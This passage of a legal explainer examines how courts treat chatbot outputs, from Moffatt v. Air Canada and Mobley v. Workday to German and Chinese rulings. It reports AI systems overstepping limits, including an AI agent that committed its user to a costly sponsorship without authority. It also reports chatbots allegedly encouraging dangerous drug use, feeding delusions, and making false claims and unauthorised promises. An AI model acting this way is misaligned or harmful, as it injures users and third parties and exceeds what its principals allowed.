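# How courts classify chatbot outputs: defective product, protected speech or act of an agent

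## Why the legal category of a chatbot's words matters

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. The best known, OpenAI's ChatGPT, answers questions on medicine, law, money and personal problems for hundreds of millions of people. Some answers are wrong or dangerous, and some people who act on them are harmed. A court hearing a resulting claim has to decide how to classify the answer. It may treat the answer as the output of a defective product, as constitutionally protected speech, as a statement by the company that runs the chatbot, or as the act of that company's agent. The choice affects whom the injured person can sue, what they have to prove and which defences the company can raise.

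US courts have many such claims before them but have reached a final decision on few. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, mainly over safety promises that they call unfounded. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will now consider many of the same claims in parallel, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). California has combined many of the private suits into one coordinated proceeding. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that bereaved families in San Francisco were still waiting on 1 December 2026 to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

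### How an answer comes about, and who might answer for it

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes some text, calculates how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. The developer, the company that trains the model, sets the goal of predicting text well and has computers adjust billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit an enormous body of writing. The model can then continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer has people judge sample answers and tunes the model towards the ones they prefer. The deployer, the company that offers the chatbot to customers under its own name, adds written instructions about tone and subject, and perhaps filters, before the user asks a question. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, while an airline or a bank usually licenses someone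 else's model.

Nobody chooses the specific text, voice or action that a model produces. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, compares the model to a die with astronomically many sides, in that the company shaped the odds but did not choose the face that came up. Older law fits this badly because it usually deals with an author who wrote the words or a manufacturer who built the thing, while a chatbot's answer reads like an author's work but comes from something a manufacturer built.

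Several parties can be sued over a chatbot's output. In *Garcia*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI app, its two founders and Google, which she described as a supplier of components, over her 14-year-old's suicide (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). Users can be sued too. The estate of a man killed in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued both OpenAI and the student accused of killing him.

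Many victims are users of the chatbot, but others never used it, such as people falsely accused in its output or relatives and strangers whom a user attacks. Fortune (2025) reports that the heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman, allege that ChatGPT fed her son's paranoid delusions about her before he killed her. She had not agreed to any terms of service and could not have heeded a warning on the screen.

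### The wrongs a plaintiff can allege

Most of the private suits rest on torts, which are wrongs other than broken contracts for which the injured person can claim money. In the United States, tort law is largely state law developed by judges case by case, so two states may classify the same chatbot differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists compensation, deterrence and punishment as tort law's three purposes. Deterrence is the purpose that links these cases to how companies train and test their models.

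Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care towards someone to whom the defendant owed a duty of care. A driver who looks at a phone instead of the road and hits a cyclist is negligent. The cyclist must prove the duty, the breach, the injury and the causal link. To prove the link, the cyclist must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the connection is direct enough that the driver could reasonably have anticipated such a result.

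Under strict product liability, if the handle of a new kettle comes off and the water scalds the cook, the seller owes compensation for the defect no matter how careful the seller was. One reason courts give is that a business can bear or insure the loss more easily than a customer can. If every kettle of that model has the same weak handle, lawyers call the flaw a design defect.

Negligent misrepresentation is a careless false statement that causes a loss to someone who reasonably relied on it, as when a surveyor tells a buyer that a roof is sound without having looked at it. American courts apply this tort mainly to financial losses, though a related rule covers physical injury from careless false information. Defamation law protects a person's reputation against false statements of fact made to others, such as telling an employer that an honest bookkeeper stole from the till.

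Under vicarious liability, one party is legally responsible for another's wrong. If a delivery driver carelessly causes a crash while making deliveries, the driver's employer is also liable, but ordinarily not for a crash the driver causes on a weekend trip to the beach.

### What each stage of a lawsuit decides

News reports often say that a court has "ruled" that a chatbot is a product or that its output is not speech. The legal weight of such a ruling depends on how far the case had progressed when the judge made it.

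| Stage | What it decides | Effect on later cases |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss (in California state courts, a demurrer) | Whether the complaint describes a wrong that the law recognises, supposing that all its factual allegations are true | Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive but need not follow it; the same judge can return to the question once there is evidence |
| Summary judgment | Whether the evidence leaves any real dispute of fact for a trial; if it does not, the judge applies the law and decides | Binds the parties on the claims it resolves; persuasive elsewhere |
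| Verdict | What happened, whether it meets the legal test that the judge has explained, and usually how much the defendant owes | Binds the parties once the court enters judgment; creates no rule of law |
| Settlement | Nothing about fact or law; the parties agree to end the case | None, though earlier rulings in the case usually stay available for others to cite |

Only appellate rulings bind other courts, and they bind only the courts below the one that ruled. A state's highest court has final authority over that state's tort law, even for federal judges. *Garcia*, the most cited chatbot case so far, produced no appellate ruling. The judge let most of the claims past a motion to dismiss in May 2025 and refused the defendants an early appeal that July, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026.

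### One wrong answer under four classifications

Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot under its own name, using a model it licenses from a developer. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether she can add ibuprofen for back pain. The chatbot replies that the two medicines are safe together, but the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. She takes both for a week and ends up in hospital.

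If the answer is the output of a product, she can sue the developer and the pharmacy chain, provided the court regards each as a commercial seller. She must prove that they supplied a product, that it was defective when they supplied it and that the defect caused the bleeding, but she need not prove that anyone was careless. The companies will reply that a chatbot is a service, or that her complaint is about information rather than a product. They may add that no safer design was feasible, or that a notice on the screen told her to ask a pharmacist. The argument about information is difficult for her because she was injured by believing what she read, whereas a loose kettle handle scalds people whatever they believe. Hilbert concedes that where the speech itself is the harm, the law has no clear basis for distinguishing product from speech. Her lawyers would therefore argue that the chatbot's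 design was defective, for example because it answers questions about drug interactions without consulting a drug database.

Protected speech is a defence that the developer or the pharmacy chain would raise against her claim for negligence or a defective product. They would argue that the First Amendment, which protects speech under the US constitution, bars a court from making them pay for what the answer said. If the defence succeeds in full, she loses even if she can prove that they were careless, the answer was false and she was injured. It might not succeed in full, because American law allows suits over some kinds of speech, including defamation and fraud. A court would also have to decide whose speech the answer was, or whether the customer's own interest in receiving information is enough for the First Amendment to apply.

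If a court treats the answer as the company's own statement, the customer's claim is against the pharmacy chain, whose name was on the chatbot. A Canadian tribunal took roughly this approach to Air Canada in 2024. The customer must show that the statement was false, that the chain took too little care to make sure it was true, that she reasonably relied on it and that this harmed her. The developer is harder to hold liable because it told her nothing in its own name. The chain would likely argue that it was unreasonable to rely on a chatbot for medical advice, especially if it had warned against doing so.

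The last category is the act of an agent. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. In AI, the word means a model that carries out tasks by itself, which hardly describes a chatbot that only answers questions. To hold the pharmacy chain liable for the act of an agent in the legal sense, the customer would have to show that the chain entrusted the chatbot with answering questions about medicines, that this answer fell within that task, and that the same answer from a human assistant would have been a wrong. The advantage for her is that the chain would then be liable even if it had chosen and supervised the chatbot with care. But the chain can reply that software cannot agree to anything or commit a tort, so the chatbot has committed no wrong for which the chain could be liable. Existing law supports that reply. *How Should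 the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has ruled on the status of AI systems, it classes them as objects, which hold no rights or duties.

She could also plead ordinary negligence against either company without settling whether the chatbot is a product or an agent. But she would have to prove what the developer or the chain should have done differently, and they hold most of the evidence about training and testing. In practice, plaintiffs plead several theories at once. The estate in the Florida State University case pleads negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, and the category a court accepts may differ from claim to claim.

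Suits similar to the invented one have already been filed. Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from lawyers for the parents of Sam Nelson, alleges that ChatGPT coached their son to mix Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug, and recommended a dose on the day he died in May 2025. The lawyers say the combination that killed him also included alcohol, so OpenAI could dispute causation. Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking treatment before a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, which could develop into a defence that relying on its advice was unreasonable.

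### Hilbert's four routes

Martin Hilbert, a communication scholar at the University of California, Davis, identified four areas of law in which American courts have moved towards holding AI companies responsible, in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, on 30 October 2026. Two of them, product liability and agency law, give plaintiffs grounds to sue. The other two, Section 230 and the First Amendment, give companies defences, which Hilbert sees as starting to weaken. Section 230 is the 1996 statute that keeps courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what someone else provided, but judges have begun to separate a platform's design from the content it carries. Under the First Amendment, the question is whose speech an output is when no person chose the words.

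The cases give the map less support than that image suggests. Of the four that Hilbert treats as landmarks, only *Garcia* concerns a chatbot. Two concern social media, and one concerns hiring software. Hilbert writes that a company in the hiring case, *Mobley v. Workday*, was "held liable", but the judge had only allowed the claim to go forward. A jury did find against Meta and Google in one of the social media cases. Hilbert has also given expert testimony in litigation over social media algorithms and AI, and thanks a lawyer whose firm represents plaintiffs in such suits, including Sam Nelson's parents.

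Hilbert sees a single principle behind the four routes, that responsibility follows human intention through every stage of building and using a model. People chose the goal of training, selected the data and feedback, decided which customers would use the chatbot and with what safeguards, typed the question, and were responsible for watching for harm afterwards. At each stage, a court can ask whether a party was responsible for the choice, whether the choice caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the loss the party should bear. In the warfarin case, the developer would answer for the model's known tendency to state falsehoods confidently, and the pharmacy chain would answer for giving patients a model with that tendency.

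An obvious objection is that, as the Congressional Research Service notes, neither negligence nor product liability requires proof that the defendant meant to injure anyone. The kettle-maker is liable although nobody there wanted a weak handle. Hilbert answers that nobody need have intended the particular output, so long as deliberate decisions made that category of output a foreseeable risk. But this test rests mainly on foreseeability, which was already part of negligence law, and the kettle's shape was a deliberate choice too. The principle is more useful against the claim that no one can be responsible for words that no one chose, because it directs a court to decisions that people did make. It helps much less with dividing liability between the developer and the pharmacy chain, a problem that Hilbert lists among the gaps still to close. The four routes also don't cover misrepresentation,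 where the customer's complaint is simply that the pharmacy told her something false.

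## A company's chatbot as the company's own statement

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the best-known case about a customer-service chatbot, a Canadian passenger won a misrepresentation claim over the price of two flights. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided the case.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot there about bereavement fares, which are discounted fares for people travelling because a close relative has died. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could still claim the reduced rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where Air Canada said the policy did not cover requests made after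 the trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline and got an estimate of about 380 Canadian dollars each way, though nothing suggests that they discussed claiming the discount later. Moffatt then paid $794.98 for the flight out and $845.38 for the return, and applied for the refund the day before flying home. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline later argued that it had offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt had not accepted.

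Tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided the case from written submissions, without a hearing. Air Canada gave no figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers used the $380 estimate, added taxes and charges, and awarded Moffatt the difference between that amount and what Moffatt had paid, $650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

### How the tribunal found negligent misrepresentation

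Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. Rivers treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation and applied a five-part test from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada judgment.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What the tribunal found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, because it was providing a service to a consumer |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's policy page |
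| Air Canada made the statement negligently | The airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was right and another wrong |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at short notice knowing that the full fare applied |

The finding of negligence is the weakest of the five. Rivers reasoned that Air Canada had not explained why the policy page deserved more trust than the chatbot, or why customers should check one against the other. Those are good reasons to think Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, but they have little to do with how carefully the airline built, tested or updated the chatbot. The Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman regrets this gap and suggests that Air Canada might have used evidence of training and testing to argue that it had not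 been careless, even though the answer was wrong.

Strictly, the missing evidence should have counted against Moffatt, who had the burden of proof. In practice, Rivers treated a false answer about the airline's own policy as sufficient unless the airline could explain it. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a possible trend towards companies being, in effect, strictly liable for what their website chatbots tell people. That may be right for companies that offer no explanation, but the tribunal did not have to decide how to treat a company with good records.

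### Why the airline could not blame the chatbot

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives", including the chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The often repeated claim that Air Canada called its chatbot a separate legal entity therefore comes from the tribunal's reading of a vaguer argument. The argument would normally fail even for human staff, since an airline is ordinarily liable for what its desk clerks tell passengers about fares.

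Rivers treated the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site, whether a customer read it on a fixed page or in a chat window. This avoided the question of whether software can legally be an agent, which would have arisen if Rivers had compared the chatbot to a desk clerk and held Air Canada liable as a principal is for its agent.

On this view, the statement and the carelessness were both Air Canada's own, so the law does not have to hold the airline liable for anyone else's wrong. *Moffatt* therefore does not rest on agency law, although people often cite it as if it did. A claimant can lose the case because of this distinction, since anyone who follows *Moffatt* has to show that the company itself took too little care, which vicarious liability does not require.

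Canadian courts had already reasoned this way about simpler software. Sookman quotes a British Columbia judge in an earlier case: "Liability is not avoided by automating the actions in question." California has since put a similar idea into statute. Under AB 316, enacted in 2025, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. DLA Piper notes that a defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else shares the blame.

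### The limits of a small-claims decision

The tribunal hears claims of up to $5,000, according to the Canadian law firm Lerners, and its decisions bind the parties but not other courts. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the private-law scholar Steve Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "only rather superficially".

Rivers also had no evidence about how the chatbot worked. An airline spokesperson later told the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine* that the chatbot predated generative AI (*Proving AI's misrepresentations*). The law firm McMillan had already suggested in *A Word of Caution* that the chatbot may have matched keywords to scripted replies, one of which was wrong or out of date. If so, a person wrote the false sentence, so the case resembles one about a misprinted leaflet and doesn't test how courts would treat a sentence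 composed by a language model.

Air Canada also relied on its domestic tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never produced the relevant part. Rivers held that a company cannot prove a contractual defence just by describing the contract. An airline that produced its tariff might succeed with the same defence.

The developer's liability is also unsettled. Meghan Bridges, a commercial litigator, told National Magazine that the big unanswered question is whether an AI company owes a duty of care to a consumer with whom it has no contract. Another lawyer, Kirsten Thompson, said developers and deployers will likely blame each other, as a staffing agency and an employer might when a temp causes problems. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons expect courts to put the risk on the deployer at first, at least when the claimant is a consumer.

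### A generative chatbot at a German clinic

A stronger authority is the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's ruling of 12 May 2026 in Germany against Aesthetify, a company that offers cosmetic treatments. The company's website had a chatbot that answered questions and booked appointments. When someone asked whether the two managing directors, doctors known in the media as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, the chatbot answered yes. Neither had completed specialist training, and two other titles that the chatbot gave them do not exist. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sued for misleading commercial conduct, and the court ruled in its favour on every point.

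Aesthetify set out in full the argument that Air Canada is said to have made. The company said an outside contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on the clinic's own web pages and FAQs, which contained no false claim about the two doctors. It argued that the chatbot then generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human had decided on any particular answer and nobody could tell what had caused the error.

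The judges were willing to assume that the chatbot worked that way, but still treated its answers as the company's own conduct. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and had set the limits on its answers. After the complaint, it had also easily fixed the fault by instructing the chatbot to reply neutrally to questions containing the German word for a medical specialist and adding a filter that blocked the word in answers. The court took this as proof that the chatbot was a technical means of communication under the company's control. It compared the chatbot to an online contract generator whose output Germany's Federal Court of Justice had attributed in 2021 to the company behind it. The court added that Aesthetify was also responsible for its contractor.

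The association sought an injunction, so it did not have to prove carelessness or show that any patient had lost money. It won an order against repeating the claims and 260 euros for the cost of its warning letter. The ruling is therefore better evidence on whose statement a chatbot's answer is than on when a company must pay damages. But the judges also found that, if a duty of care did matter, a careful clinic would have expected patients to ask about qualifications, would have known that the chatbot might invent an answer, and could easily have prevented it before launch. *Moffatt* contains no comparable finding. The reasoning fits an obvious question with a known answer better than it fits the many questions that no one at a clinic would think to test.

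The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. DLA Piper found no similar decision in the United States that month. Customers do not always win. The Dutch financial complaints body Kifid (2026) heard a complaint from a customer of the bank bunq who had gone more than two months without access to her savings and blamed this partly on wrong and incomplete advice from the bank's chatbots. Kifid upheld her complaint in part but awarded no damages.

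### A disclaimer beside the chat window

Air Canada does not seem to have relied on any notice that its chatbot might be wrong, but most deployers now display one. A company can present such a notice as a contract term that excludes liability, a reason the customer should not have relied on the answer, or evidence that the company took care. McMillan advises companies to use disclaimers but warns that they may not give full protection. Sookman told National Magazine that someone who knows AI systems make mistakes may struggle to prove that relying on one was reasonable.

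The Hamm court rejected a similar argument. Aesthetify had claimed that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles anyway. The judges knew of no such general experience. They thought many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and observed that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if it expected patients to distrust it. A printed warning next to each answer would have given Aesthetify a better case than an appeal to common knowledge. But if a company invites customers to ask a chatbot about its prices or staff and then tells them not to believe the answers, the chatbot loses most of its value to them.

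Two Dutch authorities announced in October 2025 that companies must tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot and must keep it from giving misleading answers, according to DutchNews' *Chatbots can’t replace human customer service staff* (2025).

A disclaimer probably protects a company least when the company knows the answer and the customer doesn't. Pinsent Masons reads *Moffatt* to mean that Air Canada was better placed than a passenger to make sure its chatbot described its fares correctly. The case for relying on a disclaimer is stronger the further the subject is from the company's own business.

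### A general chatbot on someone else's business

If Moffatt had asked ChatGPT the same question, a wrong answer would not have been Air Canada's statement, because the airline did not run or control ChatGPT. The statement could only have been OpenAI's, and OpenAI was not selling flights and had no special knowledge of the airline's refund policy.

A first-instance court in Munich, LG München I (2026), had to decide whose statement such an answer is. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about the AI overviews Google displays above its search results. When someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested adding, the overview said the business was known for dubious practices and connected it with other companies. None of the linked pages made that connection.

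Google replied that it was only summarising other people's websites and that users could follow the links and check. On 28 May 2026 the court granted most of the interim injunction the publishers sought. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, since Google's AI had weighed the sources, arranged them in its own words and produced claims that appeared in none of them. Readers' ability to check a statement does not usually free its maker from liability, and the court noted that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

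A statement can therefore count as the company's own even when it is about someone else's affairs. But the claimants in Munich were the businesses described, and they complained of damage to their reputation. A user who loses money by acting on a wrong answer must also prove a duty of care and reasonable reliance, which are both harder to establish against the operator of a general chatbot than against an airline.

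### Promises and tricks

The chatbot's reply to Moffatt was a statement of fact about the airline's policy, but it could also be read as a promise to refund anyone who applied within 90 days. A claimant suing for misrepresentation must prove carelessness, and the court tries to restore the position the claimant would have been in without the false statement. To win for breach of contract, the claimant must prove that the company committed itself, and can then claim what it promised even if it was careful. Moffatt would probably have received the same sum either way, because a passenger who knew the true policy could have asked for the reduced fare before flying.

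The amount a customer loses by believing a chatbot can also differ greatly from the amount they would gain if its words were a binding offer. If a chatbot tells a customer that a shop gives everyone a free television, the customer loses little by believing it, perhaps a bus fare, but would gain a television if the offer were binding.

A company can be bound by a contract that its computer makes. Sookman cites *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, a 1972 case in which a US appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had renewed. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the judges wrote. But the insurer used that computer to renew policies. A company that lets a chatbot quote prices and take orders is in a similar position. If the chatbot only answers questions, the company has a better argument that it never meant to make offers through it.

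Suppose a user instructs a car dealer's chatbot to agree to everything and then gets it to "sell" a new car for one dollar. The dealer can't avoid responsibility by disowning the chatbot, because the reply appears on its website, just as the bereavement answer appeared on Air Canada's. Its simpler defence is that the user knows it intended no such sale, since courts generally ask what a reasonable person in the customer's position would have understood. A claim for misrepresentation fails too, because the user did not reasonably rely on the reply. A generous but believable offer, such as a 20 per cent discount, would be a much closer case. The Hamm court left open whether a company is responsible for errors that a user provokes with slanted questions, because the questions put to Aesthetify's chatbot were neutral.

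### The chatbot that offered 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court has ruled on a chatbot's promise. The fullest account is *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a court newspaper's report reprinted by 浙江法治报, a legal newspaper in Zhejiang province. In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang objected, it insisted it was right and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it turned out to be wrong. Liang then showed it the college's admissions information, and it admitted the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, asking for 9,999 yuan.

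He lost, and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had taken effect, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons. The judgment was still unpublished in February 2026, so its reasoning is known from summaries.

On the promise, the court held that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding declaration, whether for itself or as the company's agent, representative or messenger. The court also reasoned that the company had not used the chatbot to make commitments or indicated that it would stand by whatever the chatbot generated, and that ordinary expectations did not entitle Liang to rely on a randomly generated offer of money. The reason about how the company used the chatbot is the most useful for other cases, because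 it would not protect a shop that has its chatbot negotiate discounts. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions another empty offer, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan for his poetry and gave a date for signing the contract.

For the false information about the campus, the court classed the chatbot as a service and applied the ordinary rule that a claimant must prove fault. Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits, but they need only make a reasonable effort to ensure accuracy. The court found that the company had made that effort because it used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents before it answers, and displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. The on-screen notice stated that content was for reference only and that users should examine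 it carefully, according to a Xinhua report in 浙江法治报 (2026).

Liang also failed to prove any loss, which alone would have defeated a claim for negligent misrepresentation in British Columbia. He claimed that he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the facts, but he produced no evidence, and the court found that the error had not affected his decision about where to apply.

Differences in the facts help reconcile the results in Hangzhou and British Columbia. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and had receipts for the loss, and the airline offered no evidence of care. Liang caught the mistake himself after asking a general chatbot about someone else's college, and the company could document its precautions. The real disagreement is over warnings, which helped the company in Hangzhou considerably more than the Hamm judges' reasoning suggests they would help a clinic.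 But according to CTILS, the Chinese court expects conspicuous warnings at the right moment when a question concerns someone's safety or property, and stronger technical safeguards from services in healthcare, counselling or emotional companionship. Under that standard, the pharmacy chain whose chatbot approved ibuprofen with warfarin could not rely on a general notice that answers are for reference only.

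## When software counts as an agent in law

A claimant who can't show that a company was careless, as the claimant in *Moffatt* did, may turn to agency law instead. But agency law requires someone who acted on the company's behalf, and a chatbot may not qualify.

### What makes someone an agent

American judges often start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a non-binding summary of the law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers. Under its definition, an agency arises when one person, the principal, shows that they want another person, the agent, to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. The two need not sign anything or know that the law calls their arrangement an agency. The control can be loose. A homeowner has enough control if they tell an estate agent the lowest acceptable price and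 can end the arrangement. The agent owes the principal loyalty.

Whether an agent's deal binds the principal depends on authority. An agent has actual authority for an act if the principal's words or conduct give the agent good reason to think that the principal wants it. An agent has apparent authority if the principal's words or conduct give an outsider good reason to think that the agent may do it. Suppose a furniture shop forbids its clerk to give discounts above 10 per cent, and the clerk offers a customer 15. The clerk has no actual authority for that offer but probably has apparent authority, because the shop put the clerk behind the counter and the customer could not know about the limit. The shop would have to honour the price.

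For accidents and most other torts, liability usually depends on whether the wrongdoer was an employee acting within the scope of employment, which roughly means doing the employer's work. An employee here is an agent whose manner of working the employer has a right to control. A plumber who decides how to fix a leak is an independent contractor, so the householder is ordinarily not liable for the plumber's carelessness. If a delivery driver briefly leaves the route to buy coffee (a "detour"), the employer usually remains liable, but usually not if the driver takes the van to another city to see a friend (a "frolic"). Apparent authority matters for some torts too, since a principal can be liable for an agent's false statement if the agent seemed to be speaking with the principal's authority.

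### Instruments and "electronic agents"

The Restatement's commentary classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which can be neither agents nor principals. If a program malfunctions in a way that nobody anticipated, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument. The commentary qualifies this with the words "at present", and it was written long before language models could carry out tasks such as booking a flight.

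The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that almost every U.S. state has adopted, does use the word "agent" for software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that a person uses to start an action or respond to electronic messages without anyone reviewing each step. A company's electronic agent can form a contract without anyone at the company knowing. But the official commentary describes such a program as a tool of the person who uses it. The program is not an agent in the Restatement's sense because it does not agree to anything or owe anyone loyalty.

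Treating software as an instrument can leave its user worse off than agency law would. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) gives the example of Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the AI agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

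If a human assistant had made that deal, Heyneman could have replied, under American rules, that he never authorised it. The organisers would then have had to point to something he did that made the assistant's authority believable. If the AI agent is his instrument, its message counts as his own, so he cannot argue that it lacked authority. He would have to argue instead that the organisers should have realised the message was a mistake.

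### Who is supposed to be the agent

People who bring agency law into a dispute about AI may be making any of the claims below, which lead to different defendants.

| Claim | Who would be liable | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is the agent | The person or company for which it acts | Software is not a legal person and cannot agree to act for anyone |
| The vendor is the agent | The vendor that supplies the AI, and often its customer as principal | The claimant must show that the customer handed over a task and did not just buy a tool |
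| The company should be liable as if the AI were its employee | The company that puts the AI to work | A court would have to extend employers' liability to something that cannot itself commit a tort |

In the case of the customer who took ibuprofen with warfarin, if the court called the chatbot an agent, the pharmacy chain would be its principal. Treating the developer as an agent would imply that it had taken on the chain's job of advising patients and could be liable itself. A plaintiff making the as-if-employee claim concedes that a chatbot is not an agent, but asks the court to hold the chain liable whenever the same answer from a human assistant would have been negligent.

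### The vendor as agent in *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, not the employers, under federal workplace discrimination statutes that define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer.

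According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024, partly because it did not support his claim that Workday was an agent. Mobley added more facts, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal statutes, supported him. As *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* explains, the commission argued that a vendor can become an employer's agent if the employer relies on the results of a selection procedure the vendor runs.

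Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted the agency theory in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). She reasoned that Workday's customers had plausibly given it a job employers traditionally do themselves, deciding whom to reject and whom to consider for an interview. She contrasted this with an employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over forty. The spreadsheet program's maker takes no part in that decision and is not an agent.

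Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly supplies a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college. The employers using the tool don't know it does this. The lawyer acknowledged that an employer would have to know what was happening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that apparently nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be liable as an agent.

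Lin concluded that "Workday is an agent of its client-employers". Workday is a corporation, which can agree to things, owe duties and pay damages, and the software was the means by which it allegedly did the work. Some accounts of the case mistakenly describe the software itself as the agent. This is an easy mistake to make because Lin wrote that the statutes make no distinction between delegating work to "an automated agent versus a live human one", and she sometimes described employers as delegating tasks to Workday's tools. She relied on a 1982 appeals court decision about a benefits administrator whose mortality tables led to higher pensions for men. The judges in that case looked at the job the employer had delegated and did not ask whether a person or a machine did the calculations.

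*Mobley* is also an awkward precedent for agency outside discrimination law. The Restatement's definition requires the principal to control the agent, but Lin treated Workday's independence as a reason to hold it liable. An earlier appeals court decision had protected individual supervisors from liability, partly because their employers control them closely enough to correct them. Workday's customers allegedly had no such control over Workday or its tools. Liability in *Mobley* also falls on the agent, while someone suing over a company's chatbot usually wants to hold the company liable as the principal.

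Lin took the same approach to California's own discrimination statute on 22 June 2026. Workday had argued that its liability as an agent depended on whether its customers were liable. She held instead that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the regulated activity, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. In July she refused Workday permission for an immediate appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, though that appeal would have concerned the scope of the age-discrimination statute, not agency.

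Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024. The remaining federal claims allege disparate impact, meaning that the screening disadvantaged a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim together, and more than 15,000 people have since joined.

On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that each employer switches on and configures the features and recruiters decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge agency job by job. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same rejections and silence from 112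 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

Evidence supporting Workday on these points would weaken the agency theory and the claim that the software caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday acted as anyone's agent or that its software discriminated.

### Human standards for programs without intentions

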